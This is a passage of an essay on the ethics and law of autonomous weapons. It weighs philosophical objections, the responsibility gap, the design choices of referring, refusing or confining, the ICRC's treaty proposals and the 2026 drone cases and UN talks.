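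Real soldiers do not always have good reasons either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who are merely likely to act for the right one. Only ideal troops would be better than the machine in this respect, and even then the machine might be preferable because of the lives it could save.

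The argument depends on an assumption about how bad it is to kill for the wrong reason. Suppose a killing for the right reason scores +1, a machine's killing, done for no reason, scores 0, and a killing out of hatred scores −1. If ordinary soldiers always kill either for the right reason or out of hatred, they do better than machines as long as they act for the right reason more than half the time. If hatred scores −3, the threshold rises to 75%. Someone who thinks hatred is only slightly worse than indifference could still prefer the soldiers.

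A harder case is a machine that wrongfully kills fewer people than soldiers would. Suppose soldiers sent to take a town would wrongfully kill ten civilians and machines would wrongfully kill four, with the same lawful killings in both cases. If we chose soldiers so that the lawful killings happened for the right reasons, six more civilians would be wrongfully killed, and that choice would be hard to explain to their families.

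Purves and colleagues object that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons, but they accept that far fewer mistakes could outweigh this objection. They reach a similar result for landmines. A mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because it would choose whom to kill, but it could still be the better weapon overall. The objection would therefore decide the matter in favor of using soldiers if soldiers and machines each wrongfully killed ten civilians. It is much less clear whether it should still decide the matter if soldiers killed ten and machines nine, because Purves and colleagues do not say how many lives saved would outweigh it.

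### Lawful killing that is wrong

A drone can also obey every law of war and still kill people whom it is morally wrong to kill. Eggert (2022) argues in *Handle With Care* that perfect compliance with international humanitarian law is compatible with "morally wrongful killing on a massive scale".

This is because IHL gives both sides the same permissions, whoever started the war. Suppose the drone belongs to an invading army, and the factory makes the shells that the defenders need to hold their town. The strike could pass the tests of distinction, proportionality and precautions, because cutting off the shells would give the invader a real military advantage. But Eggert holds that no harm can be proportionate to an unjust goal, so on this view the invader's goal could not justify the injured patients' suffering. The invader may also lawfully kill the town's soldiers, though all they have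 done is defend their homes. Eggert's own example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Eggert does not think the law should treat human soldiers differently. There are good reasons for the law to permit some killings that are morally wrong, but Eggert argues that these reasons do not extend to robots. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) give another reason to treat both sides alike, which is that unequal rules would probably weaken compliance and increase suffering. The table lists the main reasons and whether each seems to apply when a machine does the killing.

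| Reason for giving both sides the same permissions | Does it apply to a machine? |
|---|---|
| Soldiers may fight under duress, or because someone lied to them about the war | No, though it may apply to the person who launches the machine |
| Blameless soldiers should be free to defend their own lives | No, since a machine has no life to defend |
| Soldiers in battle can rarely tell who has a moral right not to be harmed | Partly, since a machine may not know either, but it does not need an excuse |
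| It is often hard to be certain which side's cause is just | Yes |
| Unequal rules would weaken compliance on both sides | Yes |

The first two rows support Eggert. A frightened conscript who shoots back may deserve the law's leniency, but a robot under fire does not, because its owners can replace it. The law could reasonably require a robot to hold fire where a soldier may shoot.

The last two rows are a problem for any law that gave machines fewer permissions when they fought for an unjust cause, because every government would say that its own machines were on the just side. If the invading commander hit the factory with an ordinary missile, that would also be wrong for the reason Eggert gives. Eggert's argument is therefore a very good reason to reject "it obeyed the law" as a complete moral defence, but a weaker reason to think that autonomous weapons are worse than other weapons in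 this respect.

Eggert would start from human rights law and ask whether a machine can spare people who have a moral right not to be harmed, rather than whether it can follow IHL. That is probably the right moral question, but it would be even harder to encode than IHL. A drone can identify a man as a soldier by his uniform, but the uniform doesn't show whether he volunteered, whether he believes what his government told him, or whether his country is in the right.

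### A man holding up his trousers

Even in a just war, a soldier may have a good reason not to kill someone he is allowed to kill. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had in his sights an enemy soldier who had jumped out of a trench and was running along the top, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because he was a poor shot and partly because of the trousers. He wrote that he had come to Spain to shoot "Fascists", but a man holding up his trousers "is visibly a fellow-creature".

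Shany and Shereshevsky take the story from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* and build on it an argument that would hold even if machines followed the law better than people. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and human soldiers don't make every attack it permits, for reasons including pity, disgust and whim. A machine programmed to attack whatever the law allows could make them all. The late Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, used the phrase "it's lawful, but it's awful" to describe the moments of restraint that would disappear.

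Arkin's governor illustrates the worry that a machine could break no rule and still act wrongly, because it cannot treat a lawful attack as optional. If the rules of engagement required attacks on enemy soldiers, none of its prohibitions would stop it from attacking a soldier who had no belt and was holding up his trousers.

Shany and Shereshevsky connect this freedom to the dignity of both the soldier and his target. A soldier who can refuse to fire still acts partly by his own choice, and his target can still hope, because the outcome is not settled until someone decides it. When a machine fires, they argue, nobody involved can reasonably believe that things might have gone differently.

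They want the argument to rest on choice rather than compassion, because critics can answer an appeal to compassion by pointing to soldiers' anger and cruelty. But choice alone does not seem to be what people value in Orwell's story. Suppose a programmer made the drone spare one lawful target in twenty at random. The outcome would be open until the last second, and the man with the trousers would have some reason to hope. Nobody would call the drone humane, though, because it would be just as likely to spare a man who was loading a mortar. Orwell's restraint was admirable because he responded to something about the man. That brings compassion back into the argument, so critics can again point to the soldiers who lack it.

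A designer might try to program restraint into the machine, with a rule against shooting people who are undressed, bathing or asleep. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a machine that imitated human restraint would weaken the part of their argument that rests on IHL, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. They are less sure that it would restore choice, since a programmer would have decided in advance when the machine shows mercy. The rule would also miss cases its designer had not foreseen, just as Orwell did not know before that morning that the sight of a soldier holding up his trousers would matter to him.

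A simpler way to keep some of this freedom is to let a person watch the drone's camera and call off an attack, but never order one that the rules forbid. The supervisor could show pity without being able to act on hatred. This gives up some of the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive, and it works only if the supervisor has time to notice a reason for mercy, such as the trousers.

Shany and Shereshevsky also concede that their case could be outweighed if machines dramatically reduced suffering in war. Like Purves and colleagues, they think the argument raises the standard machines must meet but doesn't make it impossible to meet.

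### Respect for the enemy

Some critics object more to how the machine treats the person it kills than to what it fails to consider. *Robots and Respect* (Sparrow, 2016) starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's Kantian account of the rules of war. Nagel held that even in war, whatever people intentionally do to someone should be aimed at him "as a subject", so that they are dealing with a person and not just a situation. The principle of distinction is part of this, because asking whether someone is a civilian acknowledges that he might have a right not to be attacked. When a machine picks the target, nobody seems to be dealing with him as a person.

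Sparrow himself raises the reply that a robot may be only a tool, so that the relation of respect holds between the target and the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates does not know whom she will kill, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If respect is possible with those weapons, it should be possible with a robot.

Sparrow argues that respect depends partly on shared understandings. Nearly everyone regards mutilating a dead soldier's body as a grave insult to his humanity, even though it does him no further harm, and what counts as mutilation varies between societies. A survey found strong public hostility to letting robots kill. Sparrow takes this hostility as evidence that killing by robot now expresses contempt for the people killed, whatever the officer intends.

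This argument is stronger than it may look, because people can insult someone by doing what their society regards as an insult. But it also makes the objection depend on public opinion. If people got used to autonomous weapons, as they have largely got used to cruise missiles, the disrespect might disappear even though the weapons worked exactly as before. Purves and Jenkins, two of the philosophers behind the right-reasons objection, later acknowledged with Skerker, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter morally whether a soldier is killed by a machine or by another soldier.

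Other Kantians appeal to reciprocity. Ulgen stresses that everyone who makes the laws in Kant's "kingdom of ends", an ideal community of rational beings, is also subject to them. Kant's ethics extends concern for dignity even to unlawful fighters and unjust enemies. In a later article, Ulgen argues that replacing a soldier with a machine raises the soldier's dignity above the target's, because only the target is still at risk. The article also argues that the loss of face-to-face killing creates a hierarchy of human worth.

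If the objection is to killing without risk, it applies to most killing in modern war and does not single out autonomous weapons. Heller, the legal scholar who denies that autonomous weapons make decisions, replies in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that snipers, high-altitude bombers and long-range missiles all exist to protect the attacker. He also cites Strawser's principle that commanders should not expose their soldiers to lethal risks for no good purpose. Letting a soldier die to make the fight more equal does not give the enemy he was trying to kill any more dignity.

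A different kind of reciprocity, based on Korsgaard's later work, avoids this reply. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard imagines a stranger who is tormenting you. You ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. He may carry on, but not as before, because you have given him a reason to stop and he has understood it. People can obligate one another simply by speaking. The argument against autonomous weapons would be that nobody can obligate a machine in this way. If a man at a checkpoint pleads with a robot sentry, his words are at most another input for it to classify.

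This argument fits a robot sentry well, since the person it replaces could have listened to a plea. It does not fit the drone over the factory, because the patients could not have pleaded with a bomber pilot or a gun crew ten miles away either.

### Soldiers as they are

Heller's main complaint is that the critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and feels the weight of every death. According to Heller, decades of psychological research show that fear, fatigue and bias distort people's decisions, especially in combat. Most soldiers in a firefight mainly want to survive. Several studies found less post-traumatic stress among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat, and one drone pilot said the work was "like a video game".

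Heller also doubts that a machine's choice of targets is new. Since the early 1960s, navies have used the Mark 46 torpedo, which can seek out any submarine within range after a helicopter drops it. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR mine lay on the seabed and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. People decided what kind of target to attack, and the weapon found a particular one. These examples fairly answer critics who say that no human has decided to kill. They are less reassuring about a drone over a town, where a hospital may be next to the target, than about a weapon used against submarines.

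Heller wrongly lists Eggert among the critics who think that only someone who can suffer may kill. Heller quotes Eggert's remark that machines do not struggle as people do, but Eggert makes it to explain why the law should not extend to machines the leniency it shows to soldiers. Evidence that many soldiers feel little when they kill does not answer that argument.

Arkin relies on the same realism when he requires only that robots do better than human soldiers. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* calls the Surgeon General's evidence of war crimes, and of ignorance about what counts as one, "staggering". *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that there are strong moral reasons to keep developing the technology, and that any argument for a ban must outweigh them.

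Sparrow answers that the average soldier is the wrong standard. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters cannot defend himself by saying that others usually kill three. People can avoid attacking civilians, so it is reasonable to demand that they never do it, even if they often fail. Sparrow concludes that a commander who sends out machines bound to make some unlawful attacks must be counting only total deaths, which is a controversial way to think about war.

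The soldier and the commander are in different positions, though. The soldier can avoid killing any civilians himself by not shooting them. A commander choosing between troops who will probably kill three civilians and machines that will probably kill two can avoid civilian deaths only by calling off the attack. The commander should do that if the attack is not worth two civilian lives. Otherwise, sending the troops seems worse than sending the machines.

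One can also defend the machines without adding up deaths. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that killer robots can be permissible under just war theory's own assumptions, which do not let gains to some people cancel wrongs to others. Suppose that replacing soldiers with machines cut every civilian's risk of death from three in a thousand to two. No civilian would face more risk to make another safer, so each would have a reason to prefer the machines.

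Supporters of drone strikes have claimed that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred the strikes to ground operations by the Pakistani army, which did far more damage. Sparrow does not think such a preference amounts to consent, because people made to choose between two dangers have not been asked whether they accept being in danger. That is right, but a forced preference is still evidence about which option is less bad for them.

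Arkin's comparison still lacks a test of soldiers and machines in the same situations. Heller predicts that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with IHL better than soldiers ever have. That is plausible given how fast AI has improved, but the Surgeon General's survey shows only that soldiers set a low standard.

Better compliance could also change how often states fight. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they make war easier to start, because a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers faces less opposition at home, and one that expects to kill fewer civilians may face even less. Heller adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. Suppose that machines that obeyed every rule halved the number of civilians killed in each war, but governments went to war three times as often. Total civilian deaths would rise by half.

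## Who settles the cases the rules leave open?

People settle most of these cases before launch, when they decide which sensor readings will count as a target, how certain the identification must be and how much civilian harm the machine may cause. These are moral decisions, though they often look like technical settings. Governments still disagree about how much judgment a commander must exercise for each attack, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to develop rules.

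### Five decisions before launch

A weapon like Arkin's governor cannot run until someone has made at least five decisions. No treaty assigns them to anyone, and armed forces may divide the work differently, but a likely division is this:

| Decision | Who probably makes it | When | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which categories the sensors assign | Engineers, when they choose and label examples | During development | The list of categories may be readable, but the examples behind it usually are not |
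| How certain the machine must be | The supplier or the commander's staff | Once for all missions, or before each one | One number in a file, often without a reason |
| How much civilian harm is acceptable | Senior officers and their lawyers | Before a campaign or mission | Clear to the people who approve missions, but probably secret |
| Which rule wins in a conflict | Programmers, perhaps with legal advice | During design | Clear only to someone who can read the program |
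| What happens when no rule applies | Programmers, sometimes by accident | During design | Hardest to see, because there may be nothing in writing |

A weapon can apply a rule only if its software recognises the categories the rule depends on. Kramer (2026) explains in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that software can learn from thousands of images to recognise categories such as "river", "military truck" or "person". If "person" is a weapon's only category for human beings, soldiers and patients get the same label, and the weapon cannot apply the rule of distinction, however carefully the rule is written. A higher certainty threshold would not help, because the software could correctly classify a patient as a person with 99.9% certainty.

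Of these decisions, the scale of acceptable harm is the easiest to recognise as a moral one, because it limits how many people may die. The default is easier to miss. If a program blocks a strike when any prohibition applies and otherwise carries out its orders, it will attack in every case the prohibitions don't cover, even though nobody wrote an instruction to attack in those cases.

The people who make these decisions may never see the place where the weapon is used. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* points out that autonomous weapons widen the distance in time, place and thought between a decision to use force and its consequences.

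### What happened in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two other people. Kramer reports in the New York Times that human operators had chosen the gas station and left the drone to choose its exact target there, most likely propane tanks. Ukrainian officials said that they could read which types of target the drone's makers had trained it to attack because its computer was not encrypted, and encryption might have hidden the makers' decision.

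Reporters saw debris from two of the drones first-hand, and the chip company Nvidia confirmed from their photographs that the drones carried its Jetson Orin minicomputer, which costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team say that the drone picked its own target. They also point out that the drones had no antennas.

The case shows less about machine judgement than it first seems to, because the drone hit a wall before it reached any tank, and a human pilot might have crashed too. The more serious fault probably lay in the orders. The drone seems to have had a clear instruction to find a propane tank and hit it, and local air defence officials say that Russia has been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks. Unless the gas station was serving the military, attacking it would have been unlawful whether a pilot or a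 program steered the drone.

In an earlier case, ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two combatants, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the report as unconfirmed in August. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous technology. His statement makes the report more credible but does not confirm its details.

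If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the important decision was where to draw the area's boundary. A wounded soldier or a farmer inside it would have depended on whoever drew the boundary to know he was there.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. The makers and users of a machine that keeps learning cannot fully do either, so Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame them. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007, and considered three candidates for blame when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime:

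- The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target, and they cannot control what it does after it has learned from experience.
- The commander accepted a risk, but the more the weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choice.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

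The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for launching the weapon. Someone who lets a bull loose in a crowded market cannot predict whom it will gore, but is plainly to blame for the injuries. This reply works well against a reckless commander, but less well against one who tested the weapon, kept it away from civilians and still saw it fail in a way nobody could have foreseen. But ordinary missiles also fail unforeseeably, and people generally regard the resulting deaths as accidents without concluding that missiles are wrong in themselves. And a commander who orders 100 strikes at 97% certainty cannot call the civilian deaths unforeseen, even if she cannot tell which strikes will cause them.

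Matthias's argument hardly applies to a program with hand-written rules. Anyone with access to the governor's files could see that a table and a mission setting had put the people in the taxi in danger. Responsibility is hard to assign here because several people each made part of the decision. Suppose the drone bombs the factory and kills patients next door. The engineer who defined "hospital" never saw the map. The officer who set the certainty threshold used the supplier's recommended figure, and the lawyer who approved the table of acceptable harm was thinking of a different campaign. Each can truthfully say that the patients would have lived if someone else had chosen differently. All of them could have asked more questions, so this is not a gap in Matthias's sense, but there could easily be no trial.

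Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the law makes this worse. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while the enemy is jamming its radio link is unlikely to face prosecution. He asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". On Kramer's account they also selected the gas station, which would give a prosecutor more evidence of intent. The argument is stronger for a drone that searches a wide area, because its operators know neither the victim nor the place.

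Someone can also be held responsible without a prosecution. A state is already responsible under international law for violations by its armed forces, even if no court can convict anyone. Castellanos-Jankiewicz would add enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. That would at least give the engineers who choose categories and defaults a reason to record their reasoning.

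### Ask, refuse or stay away

Designers can handle doubtful cases by having the machine refer them to a person or refuse to act, or by keeping it away from places where such cases are common.

Referring a case to a person, as AULA does with its "escalate" verdict, lets someone who can see the particular case judge it. Referral needs a radio link, and the drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas. It also needs time. If one supervisor watches 20 drones and each refers three cases an hour, she gets a new case every minute. She may have time to do little more than agree with the machine, yet she would bear the blame for the result.

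A machine that refuses to act in doubtful cases needs no link. The main drawback is that it will leave some targets alone, including some that threaten other people, such as residents of the town the factory's weapons will hit. An enemy could also learn to create doubt on purpose. Painting a red cross on the factory roof would be illegal, but it might stop the drone every time. A drone that refuses to attack still has to land or crash somewhere, which is one reason to fit a mechanism that makes it harmless.

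Referral and refusal both fail if the machine does not detect that a case is doubtful. If a drone's software correctly identifies a factory loading bay with 98% certainty, it will not refer the case, even though it has failed to account for the significance of the mattresses there.

Confinement requires much less of the machine. A weapon that attacks only submarines, in waters with no other vessels, will rarely meet a doubtful case and does not have to recognise one. But armed forces must then give up many of the missions for which they want autonomous weapons, including nearly all of those in cities. Someone must also judge correctly who is inside the area and who might enter it while the weapon is active. That judgement is fairly safe for an hour over open sea but unreliable for two days over farmland.

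For the weapons that exist now, confinement seems the best general rule, with referral as a second safeguard where there is a link. Under confinement, the commander could not send an autonomous drone to the weapons factory, because of the hospital next door. She would have to use a weapon that a person aims and can call off, or not attack the factory.

### The ICRC's case for new limits

The ICRC wants a treaty that relies mainly on confinement. Its argument, in the March 2026 version of its position paper, goes roughly like this:

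1. Humans must judge whether each attack is lawful.
2. Once an autonomous weapon is active, its user no longer chooses the particular target, time or place.
3. The user must therefore judge every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and period, before activating it.
4. Nobody can do that unless strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where there are no civilians. It would limit how long the weapons operate, how far they range and how many strikes they make, and require a supervisor who can intervene in time. An object that is military only because of its present use is a much riskier target, because a weapon that searches for utility trucks borrowed by soldiers may also attack the same kind of truck full of fleeing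 civilians.

The first step matters most, and it depends on what counts as an attack. Wood treats everything a drone does after launch as part of one attack by its commander. The ICRC acknowledges disagreement but holds that each selection and engagement of a particular target is a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. The ICRC's reading fits the purpose of distinction better, because the rule protects particular people rather than people on average.

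The ICRC also wants two outright bans. One covers weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which could include many weapons that keep learning after launch. The other covers weapons that target people, because a person's legal status can change within seconds and may depend on motives. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps his protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as he is taking part in hostilities.

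Even surrender is less standardised than Wood suggests. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. An engineer writing a rule about white flags has to choose between these meanings, and a soldier holding a white flag could die as a result.

Critics of such a ban can point out that an artillery shell cannot recognise surrender either. Kramer reports that some experts would require AI in future weapons, because a weapon that can see might avoid some of the people a shell would hit. This objection is fair if the drone replaces a shell, but weaker if the drone operates alone for hours, because an artillery officer at least chooses where and when to fire and can stop when a white flag goes up.

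The ICRC supports its case with the history of landmines, which are simple autonomous weapons. States restricted them in 1980 and again in 1996, and many states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The ban on blinding laser weapons worked better because states adopted it before anyone used them in battle. It may be late to apply that lesson to autonomous weapons, since even the ICRC (2026), in an August 2026 advocacy paper, treats their use as no longer in question and turns to how states should regulate them. On 3 December, ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again called for a specific ban on anti-personnel systems. Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, an earlier post on the same blog, adds that automated force will do the most harm to the people least able to build or resist it.

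### Geneva and Washington

In early September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text in Geneva after a decade of talks. According to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*, the text defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms the need for meaningful human control, but campaigners complained that it leaves out weapons designed to strike people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also found that the text covers human control before and during use, but once jamming cuts a drone off from its operators, only what people did before launch can count as control. The text also assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the weapons.

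Before the review conference in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on a set of rules. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The conference decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

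US policy also requires human judgement without fixing how much. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human ...". It does not require a person to approve each attack, so a commander's judgement at launch may be enough.

The words "appropriate" and "meaningful" help governments agree because each government can interpret them to fit its own practice. A treaty that used only such words would leave suppliers, programmers and staff officers to set the certainty threshold and the default, as they do now. The ICRC's limits on targets and places would settle more, since an inspector could check whether a weapon's target list included people. That may be why governments find these limits harder to agree on.

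### Is legal compliance the right question?

The legal scholar Valentin Jeutner argues that the law already regulates autonomous weapons comprehensively, both when states decide to use force and when they fight. His abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Jeutner on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (2026) leaves open whether states also need stricter rules. He warns that focusing on what is special about these weapons can hide the brutality of war itself. He also denies that death by machine is necessarily more undignified than the same death by a weapon a person operates.

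Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, thinks the debate focuses too much on compliance. Work on "responsible AI" tends to reduce responsibility to legal requirements that a system must meet, but what is lawful may still be wrong. Schwarz sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force must answer to those it affects as human beings rather than as data points. She wants governments to ask whether their current actions are likely to lead to a more violent future.

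Jeutner's claim that the law covers every strike is compatible with Schwarz's claim that a lawful strike may still be wrong. Both also worry about violence that the law permits, and they differ mainly in what they focus on. The law applies to the drone over the factory, but the officer preparing the mission cannot learn from it, or from Schwarz's question, whether to enter 0.95 or 0.99, though Schwarz's question might have led the officer's government to think harder about buying the drone.
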